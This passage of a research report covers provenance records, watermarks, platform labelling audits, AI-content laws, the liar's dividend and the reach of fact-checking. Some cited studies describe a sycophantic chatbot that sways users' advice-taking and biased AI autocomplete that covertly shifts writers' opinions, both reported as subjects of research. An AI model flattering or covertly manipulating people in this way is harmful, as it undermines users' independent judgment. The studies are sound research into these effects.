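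| Record matches the file, signer not on the list | The file has not changed since someone signed it | Whether anyone has vetted the signer |
| Record does not match the file | The file changed after signing | Whether the change matters |
| No record | Nothing | Where the file came from |

### What a valid record leaves open

A valid record proves that a particular signer vouched for particular statements about a particular file. C2PA states that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true. A camera would produce an equally valid signature for a picture of the wrong place, a staged scene, or a screen displaying an AI image. A propagandist can also add a false caption to a genuine, signed photograph.

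*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises C2PA's advocates for sometimes overstating what the technology delivers. It also points out that the hash can leave out parts of the file, so a check can miss changes to them. It argues that a check should detect a change to any part, including metadata (information stored alongside the picture) that lies outside the signed record.

A provenance record leaves out some of the most useful facts about a propaganda campaign. If the comic strips about electricity prices that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 had carried intact Content Credentials, a reader could have learned that an OpenAI system made them, but not that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese company. A valid record also does not show that the account posting a file belongs to a real person.

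A missing record is even harder to interpret. When asked whether people should distrust media without one, C2PA answers "Maybe", because adding a record is optional. Most genuine photographs still have none, so readers who learned to reject every picture without a record would be sceptical of real and fake pictures alike.

Provenance is more useful for defending genuine pictures than for exposing fakes. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the human rights organisation WITNESS began building tools for trustworthy photography about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. A witness can show a signed original to anyone who makes that accusation.

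### Why signed records need watermarks and fingerprints

Content Credentials are usually stored in the file as metadata, so they are easily lost. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and most upload systems discard the record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore treats a record as evidence, but a missing record as no evidence either way.

Software watermarks a picture by making changes to its pixels that are too small for people to notice but that a detector can find. A watermark holds much less information than a signed record, but it can survive compression and some editing, and it can point to a full copy of the record in online storage. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that the two are most useful when the watermark reconnects a file to its record rather than repeating the same claim.

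A fingerprint is a short description of how a picture looks, which software calculates and stores in a database without changing the file. Unlike a cryptographic hash, which changes completely when one pixel changes, a fingerprint stays similar after the picture is resized or compressed, so a platform can search the database for a close match. This tolerance also makes a fingerprint weaker proof, because two different pictures can look alike.

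If the photographer's picture lost its record on the way to a social network, a watermark or fingerprint could lead the platform to a stored copy of the record, which the platform would still have to compare with the picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists five possible results of a watermark check: the watermark leads to a record that matches the file, it leads to one that doesn't match, it leads to no record, the checker can't reach the detector, or the checker finds no watermark. A valid signed record and a watermark can also contradict each other, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains, so anyone checking a file needs to look at both.

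### Why plain text is the hardest case

When someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a social media post, there is no file to hold a signed record. The European Union's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats free-standing text differently. It calls for companies to put both signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio, video and text inside suitable file formats. For free-standing text it calls for only a watermark, and only above 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Most comments and short posts fall below that limit.

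A text watermark works through the model's choice of words. A model writes one word at a time, and often several words would work equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather. Normally the choice among them is random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company instead bases the choice on a secret key and the preceding few words. The text reads as it would have otherwise, but anyone who holds the key can check whether the words fit the pattern it produces.

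A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose the key picks one of two equally good words at each such point. A human writer, who knows nothing about the key, will match its choice about half the time. The chance of matching 10 choices in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of matching 20 is about 1 in a million. Now suppose a passage generated with the key contains 40 such choices and an editor rewrites half of them. About 30 would still match, because about half of the editor's words would match by luck. A human would reach 30 or more matches in roughly one passage out of 900, so a platform that used 30 matches as its threshold would wrongly flag about 1,100 of every million human-written passages of this length.

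Real watermark detectors work with less clear-cut word choices, and factual writing gives them fewer, because only one word can correctly complete a name, a date or a sum. AI text that persuades with facts and evidence, the most effective strategy Hackenburg and colleagues tested, therefore probably carries a weaker watermark than a poem of the same length. Rewriting the whole text removes the watermark.

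Even a clear result from Anthropic's watermark detector shows only that its model Claude was probably involved, not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude also carries the watermark, even if a person wrote every sentence of the original. The detector cannot recognise text from another company's model, which would use a different key or method.

Ordinary readers can't yet run this check. The code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, because the results can mislead people. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that its text detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. Provenance is therefore weakest for text, which is a greater risk than images, according to the IPIE's review.

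### What happens when a file reaches a platform

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes an October 2025 test using a clip made with OpenAI's video app Sora. The reporters confirmed that the clip's provenance record included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", then posted the clip to eight social platforms with the default settings.

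All eight platforms removed the provenance record. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, and they had to click through to the video's description to see it. The notice described the clip as "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. This was a single video, but Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sat on C2PA's steering committee.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found similar results in a larger audit. It spent three weeks posting AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of the 516 posts (33%). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with the tool inside its app. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms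 read Content Credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, analysed the results and found that platforms often looked for a different mark from the one the AI company had used. According to IPTC, Meta put a simple tag in the ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google used different versions of Content Credentials.

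| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Marks the platform seemed to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Content Credentials from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta's tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | Meta's tag and OpenAI's Content Credentials, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's Content Credentials, but not Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About 33% | Not Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Meta's tag, but not Content Credentials |

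Much of this is an engineering problem that companies could fix by agreeing on formats, and IPTC recommends that AI companies use both kinds of mark. The tests also covered a fairly easy case, because all the material came from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and nobody was trying to hide its origin. A propagandist can choose a tool that adds no mark, and then even a perfect labelling system would have no mark to detect. The audits measured only whether a label appeared, not whether it made readers less likely to believe the post.

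### Checking a picture by hand

People who see no label can upload a picture to a detector, if they can find the right one. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS checked 13 companies whose products generate images, video or audio, and found that only six had a dedicated public detector. In 243 tests, only one of those detectors recognised every image from its own company's AI.

A detector usually recognises only its own company's mark. The European broadcasters' association EBU (2026) surveyed the main detectors in September. Google lets people check for its SynthID watermark in its Gemini chatbot, the Chrome browser and Google Search. OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, and its own detector checks for both the watermark and Content Credentials, but only in still images and audio. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal. In July, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of the company's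 own images after cropping, one of the most common edits people make before sharing a picture. TikTok's detector, still a preview, covers content from its parent company's tools.

A fact-checker with a suspicious picture may therefore have to try one tool after another. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the part of the European code that requires a detector. If each built its own, a picture of unknown origin could need up to 82 checks, and 82 negative results would still not prove that a camera took it. IPTC (2026) explains that the code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027, for example through shared query routing or a public signpost in the content that points to the right detector.

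Some software instead looks for statistical traces that AI generators leave behind, so it needs no watermark. Nvidia released such a tool for video in summer 2026, and the EBU got mixed results from the tool's demo. Bontcheva and colleagues judged this kind of detection too immature to meet the law's quality requirements, and made it optional.

### Cameras, phones and AI tools

In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with Content Credentials. Sony's cameras can also sign pictures at the moment of capture. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* adds a check that the subject was three-dimensional, to detect photographs of a screen. As of December 2026, it works only for still pictures.

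Phones matter more, because far more people carry them. Google has built Content Credentials into its Pixel camera and photo editor. Apple chose its own scheme, Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro, which it announced in September 2026. Gregory explains that the user has to switch on a special mode, in which the camera sensor signs the raw data before any software can alter it. The phone also adds evidence of the earliest and latest times the user could have taken the picture.

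If the user later wants to prove that the picture is genuine, Apple's servers check the sensor's signature, convert the raw data into a viewable Reference Image with as little processing as possible, and sign it. An object deleted from the ordinary photo still appears in the Reference Image. Apple puts the same signature on every Reference Image, so the signature does not reveal whose phone took the picture.

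Gregory calls this the most reliable capture method so far, but notes that Apple's technical paper does not state whether its fraud checks catch photographs of screens. Apple has promised tools for viewing these records in software outside its own devices. Until they arrive, the scheme adds another kind of proof that most platforms cannot show readers.

Adoption is strongest among companies that make AI images. OpenAI and Google now use both Content Credentials and SynthID, Adobe adds Content Credentials in its creative software, and Anthropic attaches them to the image files that Claude produces. Indicator reports that companies have already marked billions of files. Social platforms still lose or ignore many of the marks.

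### What the law now requires

Voluntary promises have started to give way to legal duties in the European Union, California and China.

| Date | Where | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | China | AI services and platforms | Add visible labels and hidden identifiers; platforms must also check and preserve them |
| August 2, 2026 | EU | Companies that provide AI systems | Mark AI audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it |
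| August 2, 2026 | EU | Organisations that use AI | Disclose deepfakes, and AI text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed |
| August 2, 2026 | California | AI companies with at least a million users | Mark AI images, video and audio, and offer a public detector |
| December 2, 2026 | EU | Providers of AI systems already on the market before August 2 | Meet the same marking duty as newer systems |
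| January 1, 2027 | California | Large platforms, and sites that host AI models for download | Platforms must detect and disclose provenance data; hosts may not knowingly offer models that fail to add the required marks |
| January 1, 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Build hidden provenance information into what the devices capture |

The EU rules come from Article 50 of the AI Act. *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the two starting dates. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for failing to mark content at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a simple way to show that they obey the law. According to the European Commission,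 about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The code does not name a technology for signed metadata, but IPTC concludes that only C2PA currently meets the code's requirements.

These duties fall mainly on the companies that make and use AI, but many of the losses in the tests occurred on social platforms. The European code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve marks. China already requires platforms to verify, disclose and preserve labels, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*. California's rule will apply to platforms with more than two million monthly users from January 2027, which would be a good time to repeat Indicator's audit. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* lists a penalty of $5,000 per violation.

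The rules are weaker for text. California's law does not cover it, according to the National Law Review. The European rule on disclosing AI text exempts articles that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A group such as the imaginary Household Power Institute could therefore publish AI-written articles without a visible label if a staff member read and approved them. The company that supplied the AI would still have to add a watermark.

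Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate because anyone who runs one privately controls how it picks words and can leave out a watermark that depends on that step. California's rule for sites that host models (Mayer Brown, 2025) could still make unmarked image and video generators harder to find for anyone who has not already downloaded one.

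## Does an AI label change what people believe?

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish process-based labels, which explain how someone made a post (such as "AI-generated"), from harm-based labels, which warn that the post may mislead.

AI makes plenty of accurate content and people make plenty of false content, so labeling how a post was made is different from labeling whether it misleads. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) objects that the "AI-generated" label doesn't indicate whether content is true and encourages misplaced trust in unlabeled content. But process labels are much easier to apply in bulk, because software can read a watermark, while somebody has to judge whether a post misleads.

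### Labels on written arguments

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval of about two points either way, so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the effect. It also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

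The researchers chose issues on which few people had firm views, and their label described the AI as an "expert", which labels on social media don't do. But the British chatbot trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr supports the result. A plain "AI-generated" card also made no difference there, and a preregistered test ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost everyone remembered the card, but it gave them little new information, because at least 98% of people without a card also knew they were talking to an AI.

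That can't explain the American result, since only 31% of the people who saw no label there assumed an AI had written the message. A better explanation is that readers can trust an author less and still accept the author's reasons. If a message argues for importing prescription drugs because the same pills cost less abroad, learning that an AI wrote it may make readers wary, but it gives them no reason to doubt the price difference. The label would probably matter more if the message relied on the author's standing or personal experience. Gallegos and colleagues also expect labels to matter more for AI messages that sound more human.

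A larger British study found this split between trust and opinion. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a news article about universal basic income to a random sample of 3,861 adults from the population. Half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it.

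The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) includes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. But the experiment asked people to rate the arguments, and Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work in which such ratings did not reliably match how far a message moved opinion. Studies that measure opinion before and after reading are better evidence, and they suggest that an AI label on a written argument barely reduces its effect on opinion.

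Even a warning that an AI is biased, which tells people more than an "AI-generated" label, can fail to stop it from changing their opinions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on issues such as standardised testing. Some of them used an AI writing assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side. In the first experiment, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to that side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, and neither step reduced the shift.

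*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar failure among 2,610 people who asked a flattering chatbot for advice about personal conflicts. A permanent banner, which in its strongest version warned that such flattery can harm relationships and well-being, changed how people saw the chatbot and made them less dependent on it, but no less open to its influence. Warnings of persuasive intent, which halved the effect of political chatbots, seem to work by making people argue back. People may have less urge to argue with a sentence they are writing themselves, or with a chatbot that takes their side.

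### Labels on pictures and video

Labels have more effect on pictures than on text. A picture of an explosion persuades people because it seems to record an event, and they stop treating it as evidence once they know that an image generator made it.

Wittenberg and colleagues tested whether labels change belief in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "Manipulated" and 0.23 for "False". In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

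The plain "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post, whereas the "Manipulated" and "False" labels made them less willing to share it. People also share pictures because they are funny or striking, and a picture can still be either when people know that AI made it.

Every post in those experiments was misleading, so the results could not show how labels affect belief in true claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts, some of them accurate. Labels made people less likely to believe and share posts with AI images, even when the claims were true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers doubt headlines with that label, even when they are true or written by people, because readers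 assume that AI produced the whole article.

The Debrief describes a smaller study in which AI labels made correct posts seem less credible and false ones more credible, possibly because some readers think of machines as objective. The study had only about 400 participants, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

There is less evidence on video. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) tested labels on videos of Joe Biden that mixed real statements with invented ones, such as a promise to end all use of fossil fuels during his presidency. The labels helped most with viewers who disliked Biden, who may have been watching more critically.

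### What a missing label tells a reader

Suppose AI made 200 of every 1,000 posts in a feed, and the platform labels 30% of those and no others. Then 60 posts are labelled and 940 are not. AI made 140 of the unlabelled posts, so the chance that any one of them is AI-made is 140 / 940, or about 15%, compared with 20% before the platform introduced labels. A missing label is therefore only weak evidence that a person made the post.

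The 30% in this example is realistic, since Indicator's first audit found that platforms labelled about a third of AI posts. The answer changes a great deal with the share of AI posts and the share of them that get labels:

| Share of posts made by AI | Share of AI posts labelled | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 20% |
| 20% | 30% | 15% |
| 20% | 90% | 2% |
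| 50% | 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% |

Even the 90% rows are too reassuring about propaganda, because propaganda is less likely to be labelled than other AI content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that most platforms rely on users to label their own AI content. Propagandists won't do that. If 20 of the 200 AI posts are propaganda and none of them is labelled, an unlabelled post is slightly more likely to be AI propaganda (2.1%) than a post picked from the whole feed (2%).

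Labelling some AI images can make people more likely to believe pictures without a label. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this in April 2025 on 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with AI images, and judged whether the events had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label. The labels reduced belief in those images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in unlabelled pictures by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same tendency in its larger samples.

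Some increase in trust in unlabelled pictures is reasonable. In the German experiment, AI had made half of all the pictures but only a third of the unlabelled ones, so readers had reason to trust the unlabelled ones a little more. The rise was also small, which suggests that few people took a missing label as proof that a picture was real. The extra trust is still harmful because some of the unlabelled pictures were AI fakes. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study in which labels on AI images made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. Putting false captions on real photographs is an old propaganda technique, and AI labels will never appear on those photographs.

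### When people dismiss real recordings as fake

As people learn how easily AI can fake a recording, anyone caught on a real one can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real stories fake. They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read or watched a real story about a politician who had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake, either by stressing that nobody can know what is true any more or by blaming opponents. Among people who read the story as text, the two replies raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share who said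 they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. The replies also raised support among people who backed the other party.

Claiming that a video was fake mostly failed. Only one of four tests on video found a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, and it was for the reply that blamed opponents. That test took place in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when fewer participants said they had never heard of deepfakes than in early 2021. All the experiments predate today's video generators, so they probably understate how plausible the excuse is now.

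It is also unclear how much of the dividend comes from fear of fakes. Calling the story fake did better than apologising, but its advantage over a plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance. In most of the experiments, calling the story fake did not detectably change whether people believed it. In the last one, which asked more clearly whether the politician had said the words, belief fell from 44% to about 36%.

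Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Sudan, which has been at war since April 2023. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) studied replies on X to the politician Mubarak Ardol, who in July 2023 dismissed a leaked recording of a political conversation as AI-generated. The recording was real, and 91.4% of 105 popular replies rejected his claim. Many argued that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices, private jokes and local slang, but this argument weakens as voice generators improve.

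Replies to a recording that really was fake, of the army chief Abdel Fattah al-Burhan ordering attacks on civilians, were less reassuring. Of 106 replies, 82.1% expressed distrust, but few mentioned AI. Far more attacked the person who posted the recording, and some seemed to accept it as real while defending what the general said. Those who rejected the fake did so largely because it did not suit their politics, which would not protect them from one that did. People who chose to comment may not represent everyone who heard the recordings.

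People in Sudan also doubted real video. Army supporters spread a rumour that Hemedti, who leads the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that footage of him alive was AI-generated. Mohamed cites a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, in which 47.4% of the 378 people who had seen such a video disbelieved it or were unsure. Schiff and colleagues' participants saw one clip and one denial, whereas people in Sudan heard the rumour repeatedly, and many wanted it to be true.

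People can mistake a real image for AI without any prompting. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many took the real photograph for AI, and those who did were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or rate its quality highly. Part of that gap may exist because people who already distrust an outlet are more likely to suspect its pictures. Labels did little to correct participants' guesses about whether an image was AI.

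Signed recordings would help some speakers and witnesses more than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the liar's dividend as the probability that a recording is fake after it has passed a platform's checks. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 damaging recordings are real, and that a detector catches 80% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. If no recordings are signed, 855 real ones and 20 fakes pass, so a politician who calls one of them fake has a 2% chance of being right. If 90% of the real recordings are signed, about 86 real ones and 20 fakes pass without a signature, and the chance that an unsigned recording is fake rises to 19%. For signed recordings, the chance is close to zero unless someone has used a signing camera to film a fake on a screen. A politician could therefore deny a recording from a bystander's old phone, which can't sign it, far more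 plausibly than one from a new camera that can.

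## How fast and how far do professional fact-checks reach?

Readers who see an AI label on a post still have to work out whether its claim is true. Professional fact-checkers investigate claims and publish their verdicts with the supporting evidence. Some work for independent organisations, such as PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States, and others for news agencies such as Reuters.

### From a claim to a verdict

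Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, draw on studies of newsrooms to describe nine stages of fact-checking. Checkers monitor public debate, select a claim, match it against earlier checks, put it into a checkable form, gather evidence, reach a verdict, write the justification, try to limit the claim's spread, and correct the verdict if new evidence appears.

Claim-detection software can help fact-checkers find the imaginary Household Power Institute's claim that data centers have raised power bills by 20%. It scans text for factual statements and ranks them by how much they seem to need checking. An editor still has to choose which ones to check because, according to Full Fact, there are almost unlimited claims and very few people to check them.

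The checker then looks for an earlier verdict on the same claim. Full Fact's *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* describes a shared document of old claims, verdicts and sources that staff and volunteers added to throughout an election campaign. During a live event, four to ten people work in a separate document, where one person, helped by AI tools, writes down claims as speakers make them. Publishers can make verdicts searchable across organisations by tagging their pages with ClaimReview, which records the claim, speaker and verdict in a form that software can read.

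Matching software can go wrong when two claims differ by a few words. "Data centers raised power bills by 20%" and "data centers raised capacity prices by 20%" look alike, but one could be false and the other true. Kekatos and colleagues found no agreed test of when two claims are the same. They also found that automated systems mostly skip the next stage, deciding exactly what the claim means. For the claim about power bills, the checker must settle whose bills it refers to and over what period.

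Fact-checkers often start by asking the person who made the claim for evidence. If the speaker offers none, FactCheck.org, an American organisation, searches trusted sources, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025). Four people usually revise each item there before publication. At Full Fact, the writer passes a draft back and forth with a reviewer and then with a subeditor, according to *From deepfakes to conspiracy theories*. One checker may have five drafts under way.

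*Specious Sites* (2023) notes that the research alone for a fact-check takes hours. AI can shorten the search for documents, but not the wait for a press office to reply. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, found that 53.3% had built AI tools into their work. Most used them for research or translation, and only 5.8% expected AI to take the lead within three years.

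### What a fact-check does to belief

People who read a fact-check usually believe the false claim less. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021) reports simultaneous experiments on 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered false belief by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing the misinformation raised it by less than 0.07 points. Most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

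*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which the effects of corrections largely faded within two weeks. The two results can both be right, because an effect can mostly fade and still be detectable. Short reminders made the corrections last longer, much as boosters did for prebunking videos.

A smaller trial suggests that how long a correction lasts depends on the claim. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, showed people in the United States, France and South Africa posts about the 2024 Paris Olympics, each followed by a fact-check. About three weeks later, 606 of them rated the old false claims alongside new ones. The corrections had a lasting effect on only two of six false claims, one about a COVID-19 vaccine requirement and one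 about a ban on an energy drink. They did not significantly strengthen belief in any of the six, which would have been a backfire effect.

People rated true statements that a fact-check had confirmed as much more accurate than true statements they hadn't seen before, with averages of 2.20 and 3.40 on a scale from 1 (very accurate) to 6 (very inaccurate). The researchers credit the fact-check, but repeated statements also tend to seem truer, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

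Fact-checks that confirm a claim are uncommon. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' rate a claim true or mostly true. Publishing more confirmations might limit general scepticism. In experiments by Hoes and colleagues, interventions that included fact-checking lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones in the United States and Poland, although none had a significant effect in Hong Kong. But each confirmation uses time that a checker could spend on a falsehood.

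Researchers disagree about whether corrections of scientific claims work. In a meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, dispute that analysis and argue that corrections work for scientific claims too.

### Four days behind the story

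In all these experiments, researchers showed people the correction. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) studied what happens outside such experiments. They followed 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated stories on Twitter, now X, around the 2022 US midterm elections. A group of academic organisations had collected the stories as they spread, so the list did not depend on what fact-checkers had chosen to cover. The researchers searched Google for fact-checks of each story from institutions that a ratings site judged credible and unbiased.

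The researchers found checks for 63 of the 135 stories (47%). The median first check came four days after the story appeared and about three days after discussion of it peaked. For 32% of the checked stories, the first check took more than a week. By the time the median first check was published, 79% of the posts were already out. Stories that spread unusually fast in their first day were not much more likely to get a check than the rest.

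The checked stories accounted for 52% of all posts, and about 21% of their posts came after the check, so only about 11% of all posts appeared when a check existed. Even if everyone who read those later posts also saw the check, and it halved their belief in the story, the total effect of the stories would fall by only about 5%, on the rough assumption that each post reached and persuaded the same number of people.

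Checks rarely reach people who have already seen the story. Posts linking to a check made up 1.2% of the conversation about the checked stories. Left-leaning users posted about 80% of the checks on right-leaning stories, while right-leaning users posted 10%. The checks therefore circulated mostly among people unlikely to have believed the story. Wack, Duskin and Hodel also cite research on the 2016 election, which found that fewer than 3% of people exposed to an article containing misinformation read the corresponding fact-check.

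The study probably understates corrections somewhat, because it counted only pages that used the term "fact-check" and posts that linked to them, and so missed ordinary news reports that refuted a rumour. Results also differ by setting. *Specious Sites* compared fact-checks from three agencies in 2022 with stories on unreliable news sites and found that checkers often responded when a story peaked but seldom when it began to spread.

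Platforms can extend a fact-check's reach by attaching it to the false post, and software can apply the same verdict to many copies of that post. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026) reports that Meta used work by the network's members to label about 35 million Facebook posts in the EU over roughly six months. *Fact-checking works* (2024), from the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, cites research in which warning labels lowered belief in false content by 27.6% and the intention to share it by 24.7%.

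EFCSN also cites a Meta figure that 95% of users do not click through to a post once it carries a fact-checker's warning. This is weak evidence that the warnings reduce clicks, because most people scroll past most posts anyway and we don't know how many would have clicked on the same post without a warning.

### Shrinking money and staff

The number of active fact-checking projects worldwide fell from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 437 by June 1, 2026, according to an annual count by Duke University's Reporters' Lab (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). In 2025, 10 projects opened and more than 30 stopped. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, and Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

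The total is still more than double its 2016 level, and most of the damage so far has been to budgets. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The International Fact-Checking Network found that Meta's programme supplied 34.3% of the average organisation's revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% in 2024. The closure of the US aid agency USAID also cut funding for media in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. By early 2026, 76% of the organisations described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and 38.3% had cut full-time staff during 2025.

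Some fact-checkers have adapted. PolitiFact, for example, which has about 20 to 25 journalists and editors, moved people from its Meta work to health claims, iMEdD Lab reports. Many of Meta's fact-checking programmes outside the US were still running in June 2026 (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). Dependence on these programmes remains a financial risk, because more than a third of the participating organisations earned over half their 2025 revenue from Meta.

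EFCSN wants Meta to keep paying professionals alongside Community Notes, the volunteer system that Meta copied from X, and Meta's Oversight Board has recommended the same combination. EFCSN compares the 35 million labelled posts with the 900 notes that became visible in the first six months of Meta's American system. The comparison is unfair because one figure counts posts and the other counts notes, and EFCSN's members stand to lose income if Meta stops paying. But Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 21 studies in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, also favour a hybrid, with volunteers covering more posts and professionals reviewing the most serious claims.

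In June 2025 Google announced that it would stop using ClaimReview tags to highlight fact-checkers' verdicts in its search results. Someone who looks up a rumour is now less likely to see a verdict before choosing which link to open.

Even well-funded fact-checkers would struggle to keep up with the volume of claims. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* counted 976 checks by local American outlets between January 1, 2022 and Election Day, covering more than 1,300 claims. In the 2026 persuasion contest, AI made 37 checkable claims per conversation. At that rate, a chatbot would make 1,300 claims in about 35 conversations.

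### Tiplines and rapid replies

Platforms cannot label messages they cannot read, such as those in encrypted chats. Tiplines get around this by letting people forward a suspicious message and receive an answer in the same app. In Taiwan, volunteers from the civic technology community g0v built Cofacts, a chatbot on the messaging app LINE. It searches a public database and immediately returns any existing reply. If there is none, the message joins a list for volunteers to research, and anyone who later forwards the same text can get the volunteers' reply.

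Brandtzaeg and colleagues cite studies in which volunteers were much faster than professionals, including a comparison of Cofacts with Taiwanese fact-checkers. But a fast answer helps only people who ask, and someone who already believes a rumour has little reason to forward it to a tipline. Likewise, a user could copy a private conversation with a persuasive chatbot into a tipline, but would first have to doubt it.

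Taiwan's ministries have also tried to answer rumours within hours, often with jokes meant to be shared. When a rumour spread in February 2020 that mask production would use up the material for toilet paper, the premier posted a cartoon of his backside with the message that everyone has only one. Officials credited the cartoon with ending the resulting panic buying within days. It may have helped, but there was no comparison group, and panic buying also stops once people have stocked up.

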